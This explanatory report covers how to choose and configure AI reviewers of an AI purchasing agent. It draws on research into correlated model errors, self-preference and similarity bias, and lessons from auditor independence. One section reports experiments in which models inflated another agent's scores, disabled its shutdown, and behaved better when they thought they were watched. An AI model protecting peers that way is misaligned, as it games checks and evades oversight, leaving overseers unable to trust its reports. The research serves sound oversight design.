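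Two of the families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without them. With the first type of probe, the overlap expected by chance was then about the same within families (4.9 per cent) as across them (5.1 per cent). The extra overlap from correlation was about a fifth lower across families, at 3.8 per cent compared with 4.9 per cent within them. Among models of similar size, this drop was no longer statistically clear.

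A deployed reviewer would normally give its verdict in words, and the models' own yes-or-no answers did worse than the probes. The models were strongly biased towards "yes", and on average a pair accepted the same false claim 30.2 per cent of the time. Gorbett and colleagues then adjusted the threshold so that each model's answers accepted as many claims as its probe did. False agreement fell to 13.3 per cent, with a correlation of 0.25, compared with 9.1 per cent and 0.28 for the first type of probe. The probes were no more independent than the answers, and shared fewer errors because they were more accurate. The figures for the answers cover all pairs of models, so they don't show how a change of model family affects the answers.

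This experiment is good evidence against choosing a reviewer by model family alone. False agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a company could gain far more by testing several candidates than by relying on family. The experiment is weaker evidence about how often a payment reviewer would fail, because the models judged short, fixed claims, six of them had to answer with their usual step-by-step reasoning switched off, and none checked another model's work. The researchers suspect that errors may overlap more when one model checks another's work.

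### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All these figures can be calculated only if someone knows the right answers, and a company reviewing live payments doesn't. The test with opposite claims can still reveal some shared errors, and Gorbett and colleagues use it to set a lower limit on false agreement. One of their pairs consists of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72.

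Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. On 10 of them, both models accept the false claim, so false agreement is 10 per cent. On 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. Someone who doesn't know which claims are true can still see that both models contradicted themselves on those 6 pairs, and conclude that false agreement is at least 6 per cent. This minimum is the *consistency floor*. It misses the other 4 shared errors because at least one model answered those pairs consistently.

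Gorbett and colleagues prove that no one can establish a higher minimum from the models' answers alone. If the other claim in a pair were the true one, a correct agreement would become a shared error, and an observer would see no difference.

The floor accounted for 71 to 98 per cent of the false agreement in the models' raw answers, largely because models that tend to answer "yes" often contradict themselves. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, it accounted for 30 to 78 per cent. With the correction, on three of the four datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, but the floor could guarantee only 2 to 11 per cent. A model trained to answer consistently could have a floor near zero and still make many mistakes.

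The company can reject a pair of agents because their floor is high, but it can't conclude from a low floor that they are trustworthy. The claims must also be worded so that they can't both be false, or the guarantee could fail. For example, "This account belongs to the supplier" and "This account belongs to a fraudster" could both be false if a clerk had mistyped the number.

### When one model checks another's answer

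In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to a reviewer's job. One model solved a problem, and another read the solution and judged whether it was correct. The study covered 37 open models and nine sets of problems, from sudoku to graduate-level science.

The experiments measured the benefit of a verifier as the *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's own accuracy. If a solver is right 60 per cent of the time and 75 per cent of the answers its verifier accepts are right, the verifier gain is 15 percentage points. A company would gain roughly that much accuracy if it made the solver try again until the verifier accepted an answer.

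In the strongest model families, the gain from verification was largest when the verifier came from another family, smaller when it came from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and those of their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Across the 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the solver's. This is the best evidence for choosing a reviewer that works differently from the agent it reviews.

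Part of the apparent benefit of checking a different model family could come from checking weaker work. When one of the strongest models checks another family, the models it checks are often weaker. Their wrong answers are probably easier to spot, and their low accuracy leaves more room for improvement. The models tested were also small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters.

Self-checks may add so little because the model has already done them. The Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. Verification also helped more with maths and logic than with factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A reviewer checking whether an account number belongs to a supplier faces this difficulty if it has to rely on memory, but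 not if it can look the number up.

Leniency could explain some of these results, since a lenient verifier accepts wrong answers from any model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) adjusts for this, and for differences between the models' errors, in a study of questions about medical images. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', even though the researchers hid which model wrote each answer.

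Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. A company that uses a reviewer agent to measure its purchasing agent's accuracy should expect the same distortion.

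### The same model in a fresh session

A company that has only one model can still change what the reviewer sees and does. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a model can catch its own errors if a separate run focuses on particular claims, looks up evidence that the first run did not, compares attempts that disagree, or follows checks that people wrote after earlier failures. A copy of the purchasing agent could catch the forged email if its instructions included checking when the bank details last changed.

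The simplest change is to start a fresh session, so that the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the work. This might help because of a finding by Tsui, cited in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared as someone else's. The rate of this "blind spot" averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models.

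Song tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work better in a fresh session, using 30 items it had written (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The measure was F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6 out of 100, and second reviews in the same session scored 21.7. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1, not significantly worse than a fresh-session review. The paper's first version had reported an advantage for fresh sessions in that comparison too. Song withdrew the claim after finding that it depended on the first of three runs, and on counting another run whose records Song could not verify.

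A reviewer in a fresh session can also lack information it needs. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine errors in each of 47 software design documents and used AI to help write a conversation in which a developer had agreed on the design. For example, one document set a five-minute time limit when the conversation had settled on 60 seconds. The same model then reviewed each document in fresh sessions, with and without the conversation.

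| Planted error | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts something agreed in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2 per cent figure is a result of the experiment's design, because Farrag had removed contradictions that a reviewer could spot without the conversation. The results for omissions are more informative, since access to the conversation raised their detection by 32 points and barely affected detection of errors visible in the document. Reviewers didn't become noticeably worse at finding those visible errors even when the prompt presented the conversation as their own earlier exchange. However, the scripts stated each agreement once and clearly, whereas people in real conversations digress and change their minds.

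Google's five-stage version of fresh-session review took five times as long as one plain review and found fewer of the planted errors (44.9 per cent against 50.4 per cent). Both methods found a smaller share of real errors. In 11 documents that each had a fault developers later fixed, the plain review found 4 of the faults and the five-stage review found 3.

The purchasing company should therefore give its reviewer the terms agreed with the supplier, because the reviewer can't work them out from the payment. The company doesn't have to pass on the acting agent's reasons for believing the email. Similarly, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex sees the user's messages but not Codex's private reasoning.

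### Two reviews by one model or by two

The company may be able to afford two reviews of each payment. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether the second review should come from another developer's model, using the same 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors. The outside reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song ran 900 sessions, 90 for each of ten ways of reviewing.

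A single review by GPT-5.4 scored 32.3, not significantly higher than the 28.6 for Opus in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0 when it saw the original request and 27.0 when it didn't, so using a different developer's model didn't help when that model was weak. Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
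| GPT-5.4 twice, leaving out one piece of work because a session failed | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

A mixed pair of one Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Opus reviews did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It found only about 4 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, with a plausible range from 2 points fewer to 10 points more. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was different from Opus or because it was better, and the experiment can't show which. The mixed pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors.

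Song reports several problems with the data:

- The records of the Opus reviews contain no raw model output. In one run of same-session reviews, 92 per cent of the findings appeared word for word inside the script that wrote the results. Song excluded that run and treats the other Opus records as unverified.
- Fourteen sessions with outside models failed. Song had first scored them as reviews that found nothing, then excluded them.
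- A program decided whether a finding matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Pointing to the right line was enough, even if the complaint was about something else.
- The descriptions of the planted errors were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English. The program partly compares words, so it may have given those reviews too little credit.
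- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mentions the answer file, but that doesn't rule out access.

The last two problems matter most, because either could inflate the mixed pair's lead over two Opus reviews. The language mismatch affects the first run, which supplied the headline figures. The excluded run isn't part of that comparison. Across all three runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 per cent of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews found between 30.0 and 42.7 per cent, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

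Song also repeated the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public collection of older models' attempts to find errors in 900 responses. On this data, the mixed pair found 0.5 points more than two reviews by the model that had written the responses, a difference well within what chance could produce.

The type of work seemed to matter too. Opus scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7 against 37.2) but much lower on tutorials (24.5 against 42.1). Outside reviewers also raised false alarms about real tools or features because they didn't know about them. A payment reviewer could make the same mistake with a new bank. These category results are descriptive, and nobody has tested whether they hold elsewhere.

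### A different reviewer or a better one

If the company has to choose between a reviewer that differs more from its purchasing agent and one that makes fewer mistakes, studies of voting favour the one that makes fewer mistakes. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models and let each group decide by majority. On average, a group was 10 points less accurate than its best member on the harder questions and 2 points less accurate on the easier ones, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Kohli's panel of nine did no better than its best judge on one test and was 6.5 and 2.5 points worse on two others.

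Kim and colleagues found the same tension in a simulated job market with 30 applicants and 15 employers. Employers hired the best applicants most reliably when they used each developer's latest model. Those models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random mix of models would have been, but the models were accurate enough to make up for it.

When each payment reviewer has a veto, however, a weak reviewer can't cancel a strong one's objection as it could in a vote. It can only catch more forgeries and raise more false alarms. Voting experiments therefore understate how many extra forgeries a weaker but different reviewer might stop, and they don't measure how many honest suppliers it would leave unpaid.

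Using different models helps when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared groups of three answers from one strong model with groups of answers from three different models of roughly similar accuracy. The mixed groups were 2.7 points more accurate on average and stayed ahead in all 60 ways of dividing the data. On a maths test where the models' errors overlapped more, the advantage fell to 2 points and was no longer statistically clear.

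The formula for joint misses makes it possible to weigh a reviewer's accuracy against its independence from the acting agent. In Chen's wider gap between families, the correlation is 0.53 inside a family and 0.46 outside it. At those values, if the acting agent misses 10 per cent of forgeries, a reviewer from the same family that misses 8 per cent would leave about 5.1 per cent undetected by both. An outside reviewer that misses 10 per cent would leave about the same share. In this example, using another developer's model makes up for a miss rate about two percentage points higher. If the outside model's miss rate is higher by more than that, the reviewer from the same family would leave fewer forgeries undetected.

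The company shouldn't rely for long on correlations measured elsewhere. It can collect forged requests that have already fooled its purchasing agent, mix them with legitimate ones, and test every candidate reviewer on the mixture, counting catches and false alarms. It will need many forgeries, because with 100 of them, a measured catch rate near 50 per cent could be off by about 10 points either way, more than the 2 to 6 points that separated families in the earlier illustration.

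## Whether AI reviewers favour their own work and similar models

A company can test reviewers on forgeries that its purchasing agent missed. This shows how many each reviewer also misses, but not why. A reviewer with a *blind spot* sees nothing wrong with the payment. A reviewer that shows *favour* would reject the payment if a clerk had approved it, but accepts it because the purchasing agent approved it. A reviewer engaged in *coordination* recognises the forgery and helps to hide it. The company makes the payment in all three cases, but each problem needs a different remedy.

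| Cause | What could help |
|---|---|
| Blind spot | Better evidence, or a reviewer that makes different mistakes |
| Favour | A new session, or evidence that doesn't reveal who made the decision |
| Coordination | A check that doesn't rely on the reviewer's own report, such as a call to the supplier |

### Telling a blind spot from favour

The company can distinguish a blind spot from favour by changing only who appears to have made the decision. It takes 100 forged payments that the purchasing agent approved and shows each to the reviewer twice, once as the agent's decision and once as a clerk's.

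Suppose the reviewer checks 100 forged payments. It rejects 50 when they seem to come from a clerk, but only 30 of those 50, and no others, when they come from the agent. The 50 it approves either way are blind spots. The 20 it rejects only when they seem to come from a clerk point to favour, because it was able to recognise them as forgeries.

Some of the 20 could be noise, because a model can give different verdicts on the same payment. Repeating the clerk's version several times would show how often that happens. The company should also include sound payments. If the reviewer also rejects more of these when they come from a clerk, hiding the agent's identity would catch more forgeries but raise more false alarms.

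A new label may not hide who wrote the reasons for a payment if the reviewer can recognise the agent's writing. The company could then replace those reasons with equally mistaken ones from another model.

This test doesn't show whether the reviewer favours the agent or is coordinating with it, since either would make it more lenient with the agent than with a clerk. To distinguish them, the company needs evidence that the reviewer noticed the forgery, such as working notes that mention the changed account number, followed by an approval that omits it.

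### Do models prefer their own answers?

The best-known early evidence that language models favour their own work comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who had models judge news summaries in 2024. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), leading models recognised and favoured their own output, and the bias was larger where recognition was stronger. Further training increased both recognition and bias.

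A model might also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own work with a separate "gold" judgment of quality, and counts only the difference as bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but that much of this preference was justified. Judges still showed harmful bias by choosing their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they handled badly themselves.

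That pattern could also arise because a judge that can't solve a problem may be bad at judging anyone's solution to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They measured how likely a judge was to choose its own answer when that answer was worse than a competitor's. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's, also worse than the competitor's, and measured again. Only the amount by which the judge was more likely to choose its own answer than the other model's counts as self-preference.

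On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers over correct ones 62 per cent of the time. As a control, it chose other models' wrong answers about 43 per cent of the time, so only 19 points were self-preference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, totalling 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

The 2024 finding held up especially poorly. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. These results remove much of the reason to believe the original finding, but they don't establish that models are biased against their own work, because each comes from fewer than 200 summaries and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

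Self-preference remained in some other tasks, including translation and following instructions, and was often larger in bigger models. The control could also hide a wider bias. If a judge favours every model that resembles it, it would also favour the similar model's answer used as a substitute, and the subtraction would remove that bias from the result. Most of the models are now old.

Those experiments mostly asked a judge to choose between two answers, whereas a payment reviewer checks one decision against a policy. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied a closer task, in which judges grade work against a list of criteria. Its measure of self-preference equals 1 when there is none. The theory that judges prefer text they find predictable, as their own tends to be, does not seem to fully explain self-preference. Even among the most predictable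 quarter of outputs, the measure was 1.48 for programming tasks, although only 1.03 for health questions. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

### Leniency towards a model's own actions

The clearest evidence that AI reviewers favour their own work comes from an experiment that kept the work unchanged. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes or emails containing confidential documents. In the neutral version, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the others, the action appeared as the model's own output, either in an earlier turn or in the same reply as the rating.

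Every model rated some actions as safer or more correct when they appeared as its own, though not in every task. The researchers also measured the chance that a correct code change would get a higher rating than an incorrect one, using automated tests to determine which changes were correct.

| Where the code change appeared | Chance of rating the correct change higher |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
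| Earlier turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

The scores fell mainly because the models judged *incorrect* changes more leniently. In another task, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed an attacker's hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts towards harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more didn't reliably reduce the bias.

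The models had recognised the same faults in the neutral version, so an inability to see them can't explain these results. When a new conversation merely stated that the model had written the code itself, the model's average rating typically stayed within half a point out of ten of its average for the other versions. The bias was strongest when the model had really produced the action and the conversation showed it doing so.

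The purchasing company therefore shouldn't rely on asking its agent whether a payment was safe in the same conversation where the agent approved it. A separate reviewer that receives the payment in a new session, as OpenAI's reviewer for Codex does, should avoid most of this bias. Song's experiments found only a small benefit from fresh sessions, but they tested how well a model found planted errors, not how it rated its own actions. A new session can remove a model's leniency toward its own actions without helping it find hidden faults.

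An agent that checks its own work can also look better in testing than it is in use. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code presented as Sonnet's own, the score stayed at 0.99. A company that tested its agent only on a fixed set of others' mistakes would miss the problem. But Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and don't know how large the bias is when an agent has worked for hours.

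### Higher scores for similar models

If a reviewer treats its own work gently, it might do the same for models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of resemblance called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to find out. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

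CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that both models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement assumes two unrelated models that are either both right, or both wrong and happen to land on the same wrong option. Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree 65.3 per cent of the time:

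0.8² + 0.2² / 3 ≈ 0.653

If the two actually agree 80 per cent of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42:

(0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42

Unrelated models have a CAPA of 0, and models that always agree with full confidence have a CAPA of 1. Unlike the error correlation ρ, CAPA depends on whether two models give the *same* wrong answer. With only two options, such as approve and reject, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. CAPA then equals ρ if the models have equal error rates and give definite verdicts instead of probabilities.

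Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions, once as multiple choice and once requiring a written answer. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity (CAPA) to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 per cent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41.

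Part of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine.

Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after human interviewers' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. But the experiment doesn't show that the judges were lenient. Like the grader in Kim and colleagues' study, a judge may mark mistakes it would make itself as correct, no matter which model made them. Shared blind spots alone could therefore produce the whole pattern. A company would lose the same money either way, but hiding the agent's identity from the reviewer wouldn't correct a shared blind spot.

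Strong models that learned from a weaker model's answers also improved more on tasks where the two were less alike. As models became more capable, their mistakes became more similar, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings on public leaderboards.

### A family test with an answer key

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a benchmark from November 2026, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues directly tested whether AI judges are more generous to their own model family. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and had AI systems review them. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then read every review alongside a list of the planted errors and voted on which ones the review had found. Eight of the reviewing systems used models from only one of those three developers. For each of these, the researchers took the detection rate given by the judge from the same family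 and subtracted the average rate given by the other two, so a positive number would indicate favouritism.

| Measure | Astrophysics papers | Machine-learning papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average same-family difference, in percentage points (95% interval) | −1.37 (−2.41 to −0.39) | −0.17 (−0.97 to +0.66) |
| The same, adjusted for how generous each judge is overall | −1.31 (−2.36 to −0.34) | −0.05 (−0.73 to +0.65) |
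| Split votes in which the same-family judge stood alone | 25.2% of 107 | 23.2% of 108 |
| Votes in which only one judge credited the review, and it was the same-family judge | 16.9% of 65 | 24.3% of 70 |

On average, the same-family judges were slightly stricter on the astrophysics papers and no different on the machine-learning papers. The astrophysics difference is small enough that it could have causes unrelated to family. If family made no difference, the same-family judge would account for about a third of the cases in each of the last two rows. Favouritism would raise its share in the last row above a third, but that share was below a third in both fields.

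This is good evidence about a narrow task. The judges only had to match each review against a list of the errors, which left little room for leniency, and they agreed closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. When another panel judged without such a list whether complaints about the untouched papers were false alarms, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. This second task is closer to a payment reviewer's situation, but the family test didn't cover it. The family test also couldn't detect a bias that all three judges shared. In a check of 132 votes on one paper, a human disagreed with the panel five times, and each time the panel had credited a review with finding an error that the human thought the review had missed.

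The company can apply this to its own reviewer by asking specific questions instead of open ones. "Did someone phone the supplier on the number already on file?" leaves less room for favouritism than "Does this payment look safe?"

### Models that protect other models

Coordination is harder to study. In the closest experiments, a model protects another model without being told to. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave eight models tasks at a fictional company. Doing these tasks faithfully would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. In one task, the model scored 20 of the other agent's outputs, which the researchers had designed to fail. The company would shut the agent down if it received a low score. The model could also learn how well it had worked with the agent before.

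All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, for example by inflating its score or disabling the shutdown. They did so more often for cooperative agents, but also for agents with a record of being uncooperative, and the highest rate was 99 per cent. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and called the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is much less dangerous in a reviewer, because the company knows it hasn't received an honest score.

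*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got results that differed from its published ones when it reran Gemini 3 Flash.

The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be loyalty to other AI systems. When Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions to save the other agent's files, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict and gave a justification in 99 per cent of cases, according to an AI classifier. The cause is unknown, and could be anything from role-playing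 to an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

Not every model behaves this way in every setup. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* gave four models similar shutdown decisions and found three patterns: overriding the shutdown, refusing on moral grounds and complying fully. No two agents agreed to conceal a fault in any of these experiments, so the experiments don't show how often real reviewers would coordinate with the agents they check. A company also can't assume it would notice such coordination, because some models in Potter's experiments behaved better when they thought people were monitoring them, Kahn reports.

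Unlike in these scenarios, rejecting one payment in an ordinary review doesn't shut down the purchasing agent. The company could recreate the problem by telling its reviewer that ten rejections will get the agent replaced. If it wants to use rejections to decide whether to keep the agent, it should leave that rule out of the reviewer's instructions and any files the reviewer can read.

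## What corporate auditing teaches about who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor who discovers that nobody phoned the supplier still has to report it to the company that pays the audit fee. Reporting is the second step in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, after discovery, and even a competent auditor can fail at it. US law has required listed companies to hire outside auditors since the 1930s, and the scandals and reforms since then provide a good deal of evidence about what makes paid auditors report the problems they find.

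### Why an auditor may keep quiet

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes three threats to an auditor's independence: the client's managers can replace the auditor, the client may later offer individual auditors jobs, and the client may buy other services from the audit firm.

Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A large accounting firm can survive the loss of almost any client, but the career of the partner who runs the audit may depend on that one account. Some firms also charge little for the first audit, hoping to earn more later from higher fees or other services, so they lose more if the client leaves.

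By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66 per cent of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70 per cent of their profit. An auditor who upset a client over its accounts could lose the firm that client's consulting work as well as the audit.

The argument that these ties change audit reports is stronger than the evidence for it. Moore and colleagues concede that research on hiring and firing auditors provides only indirect evidence, and studies of consulting fees have conflicting results.

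### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept billions of dollars of business off its books, partly through partnerships that its own chief financial officer ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, according to Shortform's *Arthur Andersen*. Andersen earned $5.7 million for advising Enron on how to account for the partnerships, according to an investigation by a committee of Enron's board cited in CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), found that Andersen had also done internal audit work for Enron while serving as its outside auditor. Enron's audit committee formally reviewed Andersen's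 independence every year and allowed the arrangement to continue.

Andersen caught at least some of the faults in Enron's accounting, but it reported only part of what it knew, and its reporting changed little. According to Moore and colleagues, Andersen had an internal group of experts to hold its auditors to high standards, and its leaders overruled that group's recommendations on Enron. Andersen did brief Enron's board on high-risk areas of the accounting, and the Senate investigators concluded that the board knowingly allowed the risky practices. But the investigation by Enron's own board found that Andersen had failed to pass on concerns about the controls over the partnerships.

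None of this proves that the fees caused the failure. Moore and colleagues compare blaming one bad audit on consulting fees to blaming one smoker's cancer on smoking. In both, the general link may be real, but any single case has too many other possible causes.

### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

Some auditors knowingly help a client deceive investors. US regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide the true accounts of Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. Moore and colleagues argue that such cases are exceptions, and that most auditors who give way to a client believe their own conclusions.

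Moore and colleagues draw on psychological research showing that people with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it. People are also readier to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors mostly approve or reject accounts that the client has prepared. Moore and colleagues also hypothesize that small concessions grow. If an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, objecting to a slightly worse one the next year would mean admitting the first mistake. In their account, the concessions continue until, by the fourth year, the auditor and the client are covering up together.

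*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. Affiliation with an interested party shifted participants' private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. This suggests that they believed their biased judgements and were not just trying to please the other party.

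If auditors don't realize they are doing anything wrong, threats of punishment will do little. Disclosing a conflict of interest may even make things worse. *Conflicts of Interest* (2009) describes an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which advisers gave more biased advice when the people they advised knew about the conflict, perhaps because the advisers felt the warning left them free to exaggerate.

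Critics wanted stronger evidence before changing the system. One of them, the accounting researcher Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. At the time, neither side could cite an experiment that had changed who paid real auditors.

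### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed banning audit firms from selling certain other services, including internal audit, to their audit clients. The large firms lobbied hard against it, and the SEC settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors. After Enron and an even larger accounting scandal at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which went further than the SEC had.

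| Remedy | Problem it is meant to fix | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An audit committee of independent directors appoints the auditor | Managers can dismiss a strict auditor and hire a lenient one | The company still pays the auditor |
| Audit firms may not sell clients certain other services | The auditor fears losing consulting income, or checks its own work | Firms can still sell tax services, and the PCAOB can grant exemptions |
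| The lead partner changes every five years | A partner grows close to the client, or defends earlier mistakes | The same firm can keep the client indefinitely |
| Managers report on financial controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on them | Weak controls stay hidden until the accounts are wrong | The work is expensive, with a forecast cost of $5.8 billion for 2005 |
| The PCAOB, a public board, inspects audits | The profession used to rely on firms reviewing each other | Inspectors can come under pressure too |

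Moore and colleagues thought the rules on independence did more to make auditors look independent than to make them so. An audit committee may be no more willing than managers to appoint a strict auditor if its directors have financial ties to the company. Senate investigators found that most of Enron's outside directors had such ties, and one received $493,914 in consulting fees in 2000.

### What inspections of auditors have found

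The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year. Its most serious common finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means a firm issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
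| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's rate had been 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It roughly doubled and then fell by more than two-thirds under the same Act. Audits of brokerage firms did much worse. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the audits they chose for 2025.

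These figures don't show how often audits fail in general. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits because they looked risky and only 12 at random. They read parts of each audit, and the mix of audits changes from year to year. A deficiency also doesn't mean the client's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's files but not the client's books.

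The size of the latest fall has raised suspicion. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, calculates in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. He puts the odds that the Big Four's improvement is due to chance at 1 in 14,000. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

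Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. Since 2025, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Audit firms can privately contest draft findings with the board and then ask the SEC to review them. The board's previous reports on the four firms all had the same date, but the latest ones were dated up to nine weeks apart, with EY's last. The PCAOB's chair used to work for EY. Kramer admits that the case for interference is speculative.

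Other signs of weaker oversight are easier to confirm. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent, according to Canadian Accountant. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in a year and that its fines halved. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the new chair also wants inspectors to decide where to look based partly on firms' internal assessments. This could direct inspectors to riskier audits, but it would also give firms some influence over which of their faults inspectors see.

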